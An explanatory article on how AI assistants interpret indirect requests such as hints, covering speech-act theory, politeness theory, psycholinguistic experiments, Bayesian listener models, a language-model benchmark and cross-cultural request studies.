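# How AI assistants should interpret indirect requests from users who differ in directness

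## What indirect requests are and why assistants misread them

An indirect request is a question or statement that a speaker uses to get something done without literally asking for it. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but almost everyone understands it as a request to open the window. People differ in how often they make requests this way, and in whether they say "no" outright or leave the other person to infer it. Users bring these differences to AI assistants, the language-model programs that draft, edit and carry out tasks from instructions in ordinary language. As a result, users may word the same request very differently or mean different things by the same words.

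Suppose someone working on a report with a writing assistant types, "The introduction feels a bit long." The user may want the assistant to shorten it. They may want an opinion on whether it is really too long or only seems so after many readings. Or they may be thinking aloud, want nothing in particular, and ask about something else in the next message. The words are the same in all three cases, and very often so is everything else the assistant can see.

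### Speech acts and three bands of directness

The cases differ in their speech act, which is what a speaker does in saying something (requesting, promising, warning, refusing) as opposed to what the sentence literally means. The philosopher J. L. Austin popularized the idea in lectures published in 1962. According to Chen's *Chinese Politeness*, pragmatics, the study of language use in context, started from there as a study of cases where what people say differs from what they mean. Researchers then gradually found that such cases were far more common than they had assumed.

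In an indirect request, the speaker performs one speech act through another, using a question or statement to ask for something. It is useful to sort these requests into three bands by the distance between the two acts. The examples below show one wish expressed in each band.

- **Direct:** "Shorten the introduction." The grammatical form is itself a form for asking.
- **Conventionally indirect:** "Could you shorten the introduction?" The form is a question, but English speakers use it so routinely for asking that few hearers notice the question at all.
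- **Hint:** "The introduction feels a bit long." Nothing in the form asks for anything. The hearer has to supply that the length is a problem, that the speaker would like it fixed, and that the hearer is the one to fix it.

Assistants seldom have trouble with conventionally indirect requests, because convention settles what they are for. But these conventions vary by language. In *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s*, Lim reports the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's observation that "Would you like to have dinner tonight?", translated into Polish, would be taken as a genuine question rather than an invitation. Conventionally indirect requests also differ in politeness. Lim describes a study by Holtgraves and Yang in which Korean and American respondents judged "May I ask you where Jordan Hall is?" more polite than "Would you tell me where Jordan Hall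 is?", apparently because the first wording implies a smaller imposition on the hearer.

Hints are harder, because any sentence that works as a hint also works as a plain remark.

### Face, and why people do not simply ask

The best-known explanation of why people speak indirectly comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), a study of three unrelated languages: English, the Tamil of south India and the Tzeltal of Mayan communities in Chiapas, Mexico. Chen describes their theory as a companion to speech act theory because it explains why people use the indirectness that speech act theory had identified.

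The central notion is face. *The argument*, the chapter that lays out the book's assumptions, defines face as "the public self-image that every member wants to claim for himself". The two linguists took the notion from the sociologist Erving Goffman and from the English phrase about losing face. Face has two sides. Negative face ("negative" here does not mean bad) is the claim to "freedom of action and freedom from imposition". Positive face is the wish that other people appreciate and approve of the self-image one presents. People whose face is threatened are likely to defend it by threatening someone else's, so it is generally in everyone's interest to keep everyone's face intact.

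A face-threatening act is one that by its nature conflicts with what the hearer or speaker wants for their face. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it makes a claim on their time or possessions, and a criticism threatens their positive face. Telling a colleague that the introduction they wrote "feels a bit long" both criticizes their work and indirectly asks them to shorten it, which probably explains the "feels" and the "a bit".

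If the user wrote the introduction, however, the remark is a small self-criticism. Chen cites the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz, who found that people normally prefer to agree with an assessment but are expected to disagree when a speaker is self-critical. So a user who seems to want an opinion may be hoping the assistant will disagree, and that customary answer may not be true.

For any face-threatening act, Brown and Levinson distinguish five strategies, which run from the least protection for face to the most. With the same wish, put to a human colleague, they come out roughly like this:

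1. Bald on record, with no softening: "Cut the introduction."
2. Positive politeness, which appeals to closeness or approval: "You're good at this, let's get that introduction down to size."
3. Negative politeness, which acknowledges the imposition and leaves a way out: "Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly shorten the introduction?"
4. Off record, which is to say a hint: "The introduction feels a bit long."
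5. Not performing the act at all. The speaker puts up with the long introduction or trims it alone.

Speaking directly is not always rude. Chen gives the example of a drowning man who shouts "Help!" to the lifeguard instead of phrasing the request politely.

The off-record strategy helps both parties. If the colleague bristles, the speaker can say it was only an observation. If the colleague offers to trim the text, they get credit for a kindness and the speaker hasn't imposed. This works only if the remark could sincerely have been meant as an observation. An unmistakable hint would lose most of its use, so closer attention to the wording will never fully solve the assistant's problem.

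### How much a request weighs

Brown and Levinson also proposed a rule for how much care an act calls for. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, gives it in full as

W<sub>x</sub> = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R<sub>x</sub>

or W = D + P + R for short. W is the weight of the face-threatening act x. D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. The heavier the act, the further down the list of strategies the speaker should go.

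The two linguists never attached numbers to these quantities, so Hoebe made up a scale: 0 to 3 for distance, 0 to 3 for power, and 1 to 3 for imposition, which starts at 1 on the ground that every utterance imposes a little. The weight then runs from 1 to 9. Three favours, with scores that are rough guesses of the sort the scale requires:

| Favour | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow a pen from a colleague of the same rank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
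| Borrow that colleague's new car | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Ask a director one has met twice to read a 200-page draft by Monday | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Hoebe put the strategies on the same scale, with bald speech at 1, positive politeness at 4, negative politeness at 6 and hints at 9. The request for a pen therefore calls for something close to "Give me a pen", and the request involving the director calls for something close to a hint.

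Inferring the situation from the wording is much less reliable. Many combinations of distance, power and imposition can give the same total, and a speaker can exploit this. *Derivative hypotheses*, a later chapter of the same book, gives the example "Hey, Harry, how about lending me your new car!" The speaker uses a casual tone to make a large favour seem small, and counts on Harry to go along. Harry may conclude that the speaker is presuming on their friendship or talking down to him, and take offence. Even a person who knows the speaker can misread such a request.

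To test how well the formula predicts what people say, Hoebe scored each character's expected politeness in scenes from three radio plays by Tom Stoppard, then scored the politeness of the lines themselves. Over all three plays, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, but this figure is inflated because both sets had first been multiplied by the number of utterances. In scenes where a character spoke fewer than ten utterances, the prediction differed significantly from the lines. In longer scenes it did not, but there were few of those, and a mixture of blunt and roundabout lines tends to average out towards the middle anyway. This is weak evidence, since the characters are invented and the scores rest on interpretation. Still, the formula did worst when characters said little, and a message to an assistant is usually only one or two utterances.

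Personal style was part of the explanation. A taxi driver in the plays spoke bluntly much of the time, while a servant girl hinted and waited for others to notice what she needed. She still preferred to be indirect after she married the son of the house. Hoebe proposed adding a constant to the formula to account for each speaker's style.

That addition probably matters more with an assistant than with a human hearer. An assistant has no power over the user, so P is 0, and shortening an introduction takes it almost no effort, so R is 1. Distance is hard to score for a program, but even at the maximum of 3 the total weight is 4, well below the 9 associated with hints. The formula therefore predicts that people will rarely hint to software about small edits. If a user does hint, the more likely reasons are habit or that the user has not yet decided whether the introduction is too long. A hint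 to an assistant would then be weak evidence about the size of the favour and somewhat better evidence about the user.

### Popular names for the difference

A person's directness convention is their set of habits about which wishes and refusals to say outright and which to leave for others to infer. Two popular pairs of labels describe much the same habits.

The distinction between Ask Culture and Guess Culture comes from a comment that Andrea Donderi posted on Ask MetaFilter, an online advice board, on 16 January 2007, according to the press round-up *'Askers' vs. 'Guessers'*. Donderi was replying to a man who, with his wife, was agonising over how to turn down someone who had asked to stay in their apartment. *Askers vs. Guessers* (Drum, 2010) quotes the reply at length. In Ask Culture, people grow up free to ask for anything, on the understanding that the answer may be no. In Guess Culture,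 they avoid putting a request into words unless they are fairly sure of a yes. They put out feelers, and if they do it well, they get an offer before they have to ask. The journalist Oliver Burkeman, who took up the comment in 2010, called the difference a spectrum rather than a dichotomy. A boss who asks for a project early may be an Asker who assumes that staff will say if they can't, while a Guesser on the staff hears an expectation.

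The second pair is older and comes from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who used it in the 1970s to compare cultures. In high-context communication, most of the message lies in the setting and in what the parties already know about each other, while in low-context communication most of it is in the words. Both pairs are convenient shorthand, but how well either describes actual populations is an empirical question.

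### Three errors, and what the assistant cannot see

An assistant can fail the user with the long introduction in three ways.

Under-reading means taking a request or refusal literally and missing the intent. For example, a user remarks that 400 words seems long, and the assistant only agrees. If the user wanted the text cut, they now have to ask outright, which they may have been trying to avoid.

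Over-reading means finding a request or a refusal that the speaker did not intend. For example, the assistant may write 150 words for a user who was only thinking aloud. In a chat window this is a nuisance, but if the assistant edits the document directly, it may delete a sentence the user spent the morning on.

Pressure is anything in the assistant's wording or persistence that makes it harder for the user to decline. For example, "Shall I fix that? Readers do tend to give up on long introductions" implies that the user may lose readers by saying no. Repeating the offer two messages later also adds pressure.

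An assistant that cannot tell direct users from indirect ones has to trade under-reading against over-reading. If it acts on more hints, it misses fewer requests but more often acts on remarks that were not requests, so it serves some users better and others worse. It can reduce both errors only by learning more about the user or the situation. Pressure is separate from this trade-off, because an assistant can read a hint correctly and still pressure the user.

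People who make requests are also poor judges of how much pressure they put on others. *Ask and Guess*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a husband who asks his wife to iron his shirt while she is packing lunches and not yet dressed. She is furious that he asked, and he protests that she could have said no. According to the forum's wiki entry *Guess/Ask/Tell Culture*, even adding "It's totally okay if you say no" fails with someone from a Guess Culture, who still does not feel free to refuse. This is an everyday observation, not a research finding, but it suggests that a polite disclaimer may not be enough to make an offer easy to turn down.

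People make all of these mistakes too, but they have more information than an assistant reading typed text. The most obvious difference is that they can hear tone. "A *bit* long" said with a sigh is a complaint, while the same words in a level voice may be a passing thought. A colleague in the room can also see that the deadline is in an hour, that the word limit is on the whiteboard, or that the speaker has already scrolled on to the next page. The assistant knows these things only if someone has typed them in or given it access to them.

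Shared history may be the most important thing an assistant lacks when it interprets an indirect request. *Derivative hypotheses* assumes that speaker and hearer both have some estimate of the social distance and power between them and of the size of the favour. A colleague of five years also knows whether this person is judging the work or expressing a passing mood when they call it "a bit long". Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, which help with returning users, but with a new user the assistant has only the message and what people in general tend to mean.

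General knowledge of indirect speech does not make up for this. One commenter on *Ask and Guess*, from a Hispanic immigrant family, recalled dating someone from an upper-class New England family that was just as indirect. In the commenter's family, a question was either a real question or a demand, never a request. The other family phrased nearly everything as a question. The commenter understood that people were hinting but did not know the cues.

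## Working out what was asked

"Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, so a dinner guest could answer "Yes" without passing the salt. In 1975 the philosopher John Searle built on the work of another philosopher, Paul Grice, to explain how a hearer can infer the request from the literal question.

Grice started from the cooperative principle, the assumption that people in a conversation are trying to contribute what its purpose requires. He divided it into four maxims: give the right amount of information, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, hearers usually still assume that the speaker is cooperating and look for a meaning that would make the remark sensible. Grice called a meaning inferred this way a conversational implicature.

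### Searle's derivation

*Speech Acts and Goal Directed Dialogue*, a set of lecture notes, has a condensed version of Searle's reasoning. Shortened a little further, it goes like this:

1. The speaker has asked whether the hearer is able to pass the salt.
2. The hearer is able to, and the speaker must already know it.
3. So the speaker must have some other purpose in asking.
4. Being able to pass the salt is a condition for actually passing it.
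5. So the speaker probably has a plan in which the hearer passes the salt, and the goal of the plan is to have the salt.
6. The question is therefore a request to pass the salt.

The fourth step depends on the fact that a request only makes sense if the hearer can do the thing and the speaker wants it done. Speakers can therefore make a request indirectly by asking whether the hearer can do it ("Can you pass the salt?") or by stating that they want it done ("I want you to pass the salt"). Swapping the question and the statement doesn't work. "Do I want you to pass the salt?" fails as a request because, according to the lecture notes, it makes no sense even as an ordinary question and so can't convey an indirect meaning.

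The second step prompts the search for another meaning, because both people already know the answer to the literal question. "The introduction feels a bit long" lacks this trigger, because the assistant did not already know the user's impression, which is relevant to the work whether or not the user wants anything done about it. The cooperative principle rules out very little here, since cutting the text, giving an opinion and just taking note would all be cooperative responses.

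The lecture notes also raise a doubt about the final step, in which the hearer classifies the question as a request. Once the hearer has worked out that the speaker wants the salt, it is hard to see what the classification adds. That seems right for salt, but a user who wants a shorter introduction may intend to cut it themselves, so knowing what the user wants does not quite tell the assistant what the user is asking it to do.

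### Whether hearers need the literal meaning

Searle's steps show that the inference is reasonable, but not that hearers actually go through it, and for common indirect requests most people probably don't. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs proposed in 1979 that context lets hearers understand an indirect request directly, without first analysing its literal form. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, cite his 1983 paper on the same question for the finding that hearers rarely perceive the literal meaning of "Can you pass the salt?"

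Much of the evidence is about speed. In one experiment, Gibbs had people read questions of the form "Can't you ...?" in short stories. Some stories made the question a request, and others pushed readers towards its literal meaning. Readers took longer over the literal meaning. If they always worked out the literal meaning before the request, they should have been quicker when the question was meant literally.

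A blogger reviewing this research in *Clark* (2012) calls the data dubious. Some of the sentences were odd ("Can't you be friendly?"), and the stories did not firmly rule out a request even where readers were supposed to find none. But other experiments give Gibbs some support. In *Can You Answer a Question for Me?*, Murphy and Shapiro (1993) found that people responded as fast to sentences with both a direct and an indirect meaning as to sentences with only one plausible meaning. They concluded that people derive a single plausible interpretation for each sentence. An experiment by Schweller suggests that the wording decides which interpretation comes most easily. People understood conventional wordings faster as requests than as literal questions, but understood unconventional wordings faster when they took them literally.

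Even a conventional form doesn't always show whether someone is making a request. The same blogger counted examples in MICASE, a collection of transcribed speech from an American university. All 9 uses of "Would you mind ...?" were requests. But in a random sample of 55 uses of "Can you ...?", only 17 were requests, 17 were genuine questions, 12 could have been either, and the rest were irrelevant to the count. Assistants probably get a larger share of genuine questions, because users often don't know what a program can do. For example, someone who types "Can you read handwriting?" may not have a page to show it yet.

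### The telephone calls

People's replies to an indirect request can also show how they understood it. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, had a young woman telephone 950 merchants in the San Francisco area over five experiments. She asked each merchant one question and wrote down the reply word for word. A merchant could answer the literal question, give the information it indirectly requested, or do both. For example, a shopkeeper who is asked "Do you close before seven tonight?" does both by replying "No, we're open until nine."

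| Question | Merchants | Literal answer only | Both | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 30 shops | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 30 shops | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| "Can you tell me what the interest is ...?" | 50 bank clerks | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| "Are you able to tell me what the interest is ...?" | 50 bank clerks | 4% | 30% | 64% |
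| "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (or $6) | 100 liquor shops | 22% | 31% | 46% |

The remaining merchants misunderstood, declined to answer or said something else.

How often merchants answered both meanings depended heavily on the wording. "Can you" and "Are you able to" mean the same thing, but about twice as many merchants answered the literal question when they heard the less usual "Are you able to." The setting probably mattered too. When a researcher named Munro asked 61 students on a Los Angeles campus whether they could give the time, 31 said they could and then gave it. Clark thinks people are more polite face to face than in an anonymous phone call.

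It is less clear whether a "yes" shows that the hearer processed the literal question. Seven merchants answered the question part of "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?", and six of them said "yes" or something like it, which literally meant that they did mind, before giving the time. Clark suggests that they were answering an intermediate question, "Will you tell me?", while Gibbs thinks people say "yes" simply because it is polite. Habit can't be the whole explanation, since no merchant said "yes" to the direct question "What time do you close tonight?". Politeness alone also had little effect in another test with 100 bank clerks, who were no more likely to answer the literal question when the caller began with "I'm very sorry to bother you".

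The two psychologists disagree less than it may seem. In 1975 Clark and a colleague, Lucy, proposed that hearers work out the literal meaning first and look further only if it doesn't fit. Clark gave this up in the 1979 paper, where he argued that hearers work out the literal and indirect meanings together, using whatever clues are available, and can tell when the literal question is only a formality.

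One of those clues is the speaker's goal. In the last experiment, the caller asked 200 restaurants about credit cards. When she named a card the restaurant took, only 2 of 52 restaurateurs also mentioned the others they accepted. When she asked "Do you accept credit cards?", 46% of those who said yes also said which ones, and when she asked about "any kinds of credit cards", 85% did. Clark argues that a caller who names one card probably owns only that card or perhaps one other, so a yes is enough. A caller who asks about kinds of cards probably owns several but not all of them, and needs the list.

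Restaurateurs who took no cards gave even better evidence of this kind of reasoning. When the caller asked about credit cards in general, 38% of them volunteered that they took personal cheques, because they had worked out that she wanted to pay without cash.

Clark identified six clues. Four are in the wording: whether the speaker uses a conventional way of asking, whether the phrasing is idiomatic, whether it includes a marker such as "please", and how fully the words spell out the act. The other two are whether the literal meaning is plausible by itself and what the speaker's goals seem to be. With "The introduction feels a bit long", the wording gives little sign of a request and the literal meaning is plausible, so the assistant has to rely mostly on the user's goals. If the user has spent the last hour cutting every other section to length, the remark is probably a request to cut this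 one.

The setting can also indicate what a user wants. Clark points out that a passenger getting into a taxi need only say "Grand Central Station", while someone asking a stranger in the street for a ride there needs a whole sentence. An assistant inside a document editor is a little like the taxi driver, because people usually open it to edit. A remark about a draft is therefore stronger evidence that the user wants an edit when it is made in the editor than in a general chat window.

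### Why speakers hint

People use hints even though they are easy to miss, and one reason, given in the previous section, is that hints protect face. That explanation assumes that both people want the conversation to go smoothly. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) adds a reason that applies when the speaker doesn't know whether the hearer will cooperate.

Their main example is a driver who has run a red light and is considering a bribe. Corrupt officers will take a bribe, while honest ones will arrest the driver for offering it. The driver can say nothing, offer money openly, or say something like "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here". Both kinds of officer will understand the hint. A corrupt one will accept, but an honest one could not prove in court that it was a bribe, so the driver only gets the ticket.

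Let *q* be the share of officers who are honest, *c*<sub>0</sub> the cost of the bribe, *c*<sub>1</sub> the cost of the ticket and *c*<sub>2</sub> the cost of an arrest. The expected costs are then:

- **Say nothing:** *c*<sub>1</sub>
- **Hint:** *qc*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*)*c*<sub>0</sub>
- **Offer openly:** *qc*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *q*)*c*<sub>0</sub>

Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $150 and an arrest $5,000, and that half the officers are honest. Silence costs the driver $150. On average, an open offer costs $2,525 and a hint costs $100.

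Hinting benefits the driver because a corrupt officer needs less encouragement to accept a bribe than an honest one needs to make an arrest. In a simpler version of the model, both kinds of officer are equally likely to act on any given wording, and that likelihood rises in a straight line as the wording becomes more direct. The driver then does best by either staying silent or offering the bribe openly, never by hinting. With the costs above, an open offer is best only if fewer than about 2% of officers are honest.

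People also hint when they risk nothing worse than embarrassment. *Gourmet* magazine once sent a restaurant critic to bribe his way to a table without a reservation. He was so anxious about being refused that he used lines such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation". Pinker and his co-authors attribute the hinting to the relationship between the two people. A head waiter normally has authority over who sits where, and an open bribe treats him as someone to trade with. If he doesn't accept that change in the relationship, both people feel awkward.

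People hint even when the hint fools nobody, because a very thin hint still leaves some room for doubt. Suppose Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings, and she says no. Both know what he meant, but Sally can still wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the point, and Harry can wonder whether Sally thinks he missed the refusal. This doubt lets them carry on as friends. If he had proposed sex outright, the proposal would have become common knowledge, meaning each would know about it, know that the other knew, and so on without end.

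The 2008 paper presents a theory and a list of predictions but reports no experiments. Some related evidence comes from an eye-tracking study by Stewart, Le-luan and colleagues, *Comprehension of indirect requests is influenced by their degree of imposition*. They found that people read indirect wording faster when the request was a large imposition, which suggests that readers expect large requests to be made indirectly.

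Users who hint that they want a writing assistant to make a small edit may do so out of habit. If they formed the habit in conversations where deniability matters, the theory suggests that the assistant should be careful about stating the hint outright. A reply that begins "You seem to be asking me to cut this" makes the request common knowledge, which habitual hinters normally try to avoid.

### Reasoning backwards from the words

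Yoon and colleagues (2020) turned some of these motives into a formal model of polite speech, in which a speaker chooses words by weighing three goals: being informative, being kind, and appearing to be both. Suppose a colleague asks for an opinion on an introduction that is three times longer than it should be. The speaker could be informative and say "It's far too long", or be kind and say "It's fine". A speaker who also wants to appear both informative and kind may settle on "It feels a bit long". If the colleague knows how much the speaker cares about kindness, they can infer that the introduction is more than a bit too long.

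The model belongs to a family called Rational Speech Act models, which treat understanding as reasoning backwards from what a speaker said to what they had in mind. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) has a simple version. It begins with an imaginary listener who takes words at face value. The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the right meaning. A more sophisticated listener knows that the speaker chooses words in this way, and applies Bayes' rule:

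P(s | u) = P(u | s) × P(s) / Σ P(u | s′) × P(s′)

Here *u* is what the speaker said and *s* is what they may have meant. P(s), the prior, is how likely that meaning was before they spoke. P(u | s), the likelihood, is how likely someone who meant that would be to say those words. The sum in the denominator runs over all the possible meanings, so the results add up to 1.

An assistant could reason about the introduction in the same way. The invented numbers below illustrate this for two kinds of user, one who usually hints and one who usually asks outright.

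| What the user wants | Prior | Chance a hinter writes "The introduction feels a bit long" | Chance a direct speaker writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| An opinion | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nothing (a passing remark) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the hinter, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.20 for a cut, 0.06 for an opinion and 0.03 for a passing remark. These add up to 0.29, so the chance that the user wants a cut is 0.20 / 0.29, or about 0.69. For the direct speaker, the three products are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.03, so the chance is 0.02 / 0.11, or about 0.18.

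Before the message arrived, the chance that the user wanted a cut was 0.4 for both users. The same remark raises that chance for the hinter but lowers it for the direct speaker, because a direct speaker who wanted a cut would probably have asked for one.

Often the assistant won't know which kind of user it has. If both are equally likely, the likelihood for a cut is the average of 0.5 and 0.05, or 0.275, and the chance of a cut is 0.11 / 0.20, or 0.55. This is higher than the midpoint between 0.69 and 0.18, about 0.44, because hinters write messages like this more often than direct speakers do. The message is therefore evidence that the user is a hinter, and it raises the chance of that from 0.5 to about 0.73. Later sections discuss where better estimates of a user's habits might come from and what the assistant should do when the chance of a cut is near 0.55.

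Information about the task can matter just as much. Suppose the user mentioned a strict word limit earlier, and this raises the prior for a cut to 0.7, with 0.15 for each alternative. The chance of a cut becomes 0.89 for the hinter, 0.44 for the direct speaker and 0.81 for the unknown user. For the unknown user, hearing about the word limit raises the chance from 0.55 to 0.81, while finding out that the user is a hinter would have raised it only to 0.69.

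A conventional request is much easier to interpret. Suppose a user who wants a cut has a 0.3 chance of writing "Could you shorten the introduction?", and any other user has a 0.01 chance. With the original priors, the chance that a user who writes this wants a cut is already 0.95.

The calculation assumes that the user wants exactly one of these things, which may be wrong. Clark gives the example of someone who asks a friend "What did you think of *Vanity Fair*?" as a hint to return the book to the library. The speaker may mean the request only half seriously, and may want the friend to know they can ignore it. A user who calls the introduction "a bit long" may be equally happy with or without a cut. In that case, 0.55 would describe how much the user wants the cut, and more information would not push it towards 0 or 1.

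### How well language models recognise indirect requests

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recover an indirect request from a remark and a picture of the situation. Its benchmark, READI, has 102 items, 57 in Korean and 45 in English. In each one, the model sees a picture and a line of dialogue and picks the speaker's purpose from four options. In one Korean item, someone says "I think that spot over there is empty", and the right answer is that they are suggesting the driver park there.

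The researchers sorted the items into three levels of indirectness. The accuracies below are averages over the models tested.

| Level | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conventional request | "Can you open the window?" | 80% | 77% |
| 2. Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85% | 58% |
| 3. Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45% | 50% |

In English, the models did about as well on strong hints as on conventional requests, but much worse on mild hints. In Korean, performance dropped earlier, but the overall trend across levels of directness was not statistically significant. "The introduction feels a bit long" is closest to the mild hints, where the models did worst.

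These averages combine very different models. Five of the eight were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best of the eight, Google's Gemini 3, got 87% of the mild hints right in English and 83% in Korean. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got every strong hint right in English, but only 53% of the mild ones. The English scores are all consistent with 15 items per level, so the gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 on mild English hints is about five questions. Newer models have since superseded both, and the averages in the table are weak evidence of what current assistants can do.

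The researchers also shuffled the pictures so that each remark appeared with an unrelated scene. Gemini 3's score fell from 93% to 80% in English and from 88% to 81% in Korean, and most other models also did worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that the task requires the picture, but this is only partly convincing. Random guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores 80% with the wrong picture must be getting most of its answers from the remark and the four options.

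The researchers found that the models made two main types of error. In a contextual miss, the model failed to connect the remark with something in the scene, such as a cluttered room or a troubled face, and took the remark as a plain description. In the other type, the model misjudged how much the speaker meant. Some models stuck to the literal meaning (under-reading), and some found hidden meanings that weren't there (over-reading).

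However, READI is much better at detecting under-reading than over-reading. All 102 of its remarks are indirect requests, suggestions or other attempts to get someone to act. A model that assumed every remark was a request would still have to work out what the request was, but it would never lose marks for the assumption. It could do well on READI and still rewrite a user's introduction when the user was only thinking aloud. A fairer test would also include the same remarks in situations where the speaker doesn't want anyone to act.

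Models have also shown weaknesses in text-only tests. Kim and colleagues cite Koo and colleagues (2025), who found that models had particular trouble with indirect speech in Korean, and Orsini and Brunato (2025), who found that how well models understood hints in Italian depended heavily on their size.

*On the Same Wavelength?* reports a broader text test that measured uncertainty, though it did not involve requests. The test used a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), for instance, the clue for 70 was "Early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The researchers compared guesses from a range of models with 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues. The best models were about as accurate as people, and the correlation between their average guesses and people's was above 0.9.

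But the people's guesses varied more than the models' did. The researchers suspect that models are overconfident as listeners and put too much weight on a narrow range of answers. If the same is true of requests, an assistant might pick the most likely meaning of "The introduction feels a bit long" about as often as a person would, but treat a meaning with a 55% chance of being right as nearly certain.

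## How directness varies across languages and cultures

"The introduction feels a bit long" is much more likely to be a request when it comes from someone who usually hints than from someone who speaks directly. It would therefore help an assistant if a user's language or nationality showed which kind of speaker they were. Linguists have compared requests across languages since the early 1980s and found differences, but the best-documented ones are between ways of asking that an assistant already understands.

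### Filling in the blank

The best-known comparison is the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, whose main results Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published in 1989. The project used a discourse completion test, a questionnaire that describes a scene and gives part of a dialogue with a blank for the respondent to fill in. In one scene, a student needs to cook in a kitchen that a flatmate has left in a mess. Because everyone responds to the same scene, differences between the answers should reflect how people ask rather than what they need.

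The researchers set aside the greeting and the reasons, and scored only the core of each request. In "Danny, can you remind me later? Otherwise I may forget", the core is "can you remind me later". They placed it on a nine-point scale of indirectness:

| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imperative | "Clean up this mess, please." |
| 2 | Naming the act | "I'm asking you to clean up the kitchen." |
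| 3 | Naming the act, hedged | "I'd like to ask you to clean the kitchen." |
| 4 | Statement of obligation | "You'll have to clean up the kitchen." |
| 5 | Statement of a wish | "I really wish you'd clean up the kitchen." |
| 6 | Suggestion | "How about cleaning up?" |
| 7 | Question about ability or willingness | "Could you clean up the kitchen, please?" |
| 8 | Strong hint | "You have left the kitchen in a right mess." |
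| 9 | Mild hint | "I'm a nun" (to someone who keeps pestering her) |

Levels 1 to 5 count as direct, 6 and 7 as conventionally indirect, and 8 and 9 as hints. The boundaries are partly a matter of choice. Searle, for example, would have called "I really wish you'd clean up the kitchen" an indirect request, because it is literally a statement about the speaker.

*Request Strategies Across Languages* (2013), a course blog, reproduces the results for four groups:

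| | Australian English | Canadian French | Hebrew | Argentinian Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | 24% | 33% | 49% (probably 40%) |
| Conventionally indirect | 82% | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| Hint | 8% | 7% | 8% | 2% |

The Spanish figures add up to 109%, so one of them is wrong. According to the blog, Argentinian speakers used conventional requests more than half the time, which fits the 58%, so the wrong figure is probably the direct share, which would have to be 40%.

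The share of requests made directly ranges from 10% to about 40% across the four groups. This variation matters little for understanding users, because an assistant can recognise "Clean up the kitchen" and "Could you clean up the kitchen?" equally well. Hints are harder to interpret, but three of the groups used them almost equally often. On these figures, knowing that a user speaks Hebrew rather than Australian English would not help an assistant predict how likely they are to hint.

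The averages also don't show how much people adjust to the situation. Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish speakers were very direct when asking for something small and much more indirect when a lot was at stake. Australians varied their directness less. A Hebrew speaker who bluntly tells an assistant to fix a comma may therefore ask it much less directly to rewrite a chapter.

Languages also differ in the conventional forms they use for requests, so knowing a user's language can help an assistant interpret what they write. Hebrew speakers often use an impersonal form, *efshar*, which means roughly "is it possible to". Impersonal requests made up 30% of the Hebrew data and 5% of the Canadian French. Bilingual people often carry such habits from one language into the other. If a Hebrew speaker types "Is it possible to shorten the introduction?" in English, the assistant should consider that this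 may be a request to shorten it, not a question about whether it can be shortened.

### Questionnaires and real conversation

People may phrase requests differently on a questionnaire than in conversation. In *Requests in American and British English*, Flöck (2016) analysed more than 1,000 cases to compare questionnaire answers with requests from recorded informal conversations. Maíz-Arévalo's (2017) review of the book reports that imperatives were the most common form in conversation, while people filling in questionnaires mostly wrote questions. The British speakers in the recordings seemed slightly more indirect than the Americans, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups differed more in the questionnaires than in conversation.

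All the figures in the table come from questionnaires. This is a serious problem because people may write the request they think they should make, and ideas about good manners may differ between countries more than behaviour does.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The questionnaire respondents were 18 to 25, while some speakers in the recordings were as old as 45. Flöck also counted only requests that the hearer treated as requests. This left out hints that nobody noticed, which would have been the most interesting cases for an assistant, and may make the conversations look more direct than they were.

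Other evidence also suggests that English speakers are blunter than their reputation. In one of the role-play scenarios in *An Empirical Cross-Linguistic Study of Directives* (Ibsen, 2016), almost half of the British speakers used an imperative. Hofweber studied English business emails between people from different language backgrounds. These emails are closer than role plays to the messages people type to an assistant, and the requests in them were mostly direct, apparently because the writers wanted to get things done.

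A discourse completion test requires participants to write a request, even if they would have cleaned the kitchen themselves or waited for their flatmate to notice. The results therefore never include Brown and Levinson's fifth strategy, which is not making the request at all. If cultures differ mainly in when people feel able to ask, this method will miss most of the difference.

### Why the most indirect request is not the most polite

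Brown and Levinson ranked hints as the most protective way to make a request. If they were right, people should judge a hint more polite than a conventional request. Blum-Kulka (1987) tested this in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* by describing situations to Hebrew and English speakers and having them rate different requests for indirectness and for politeness.

Hebrew and English speakers both rated hints as the most indirect requests, with averages of 7.1 and 6.4 respectively. Both groups rated conventional requests as the most polite, even though these scored only 3.0 and 2.7 for indirectness. They considered the most direct requests impolite.

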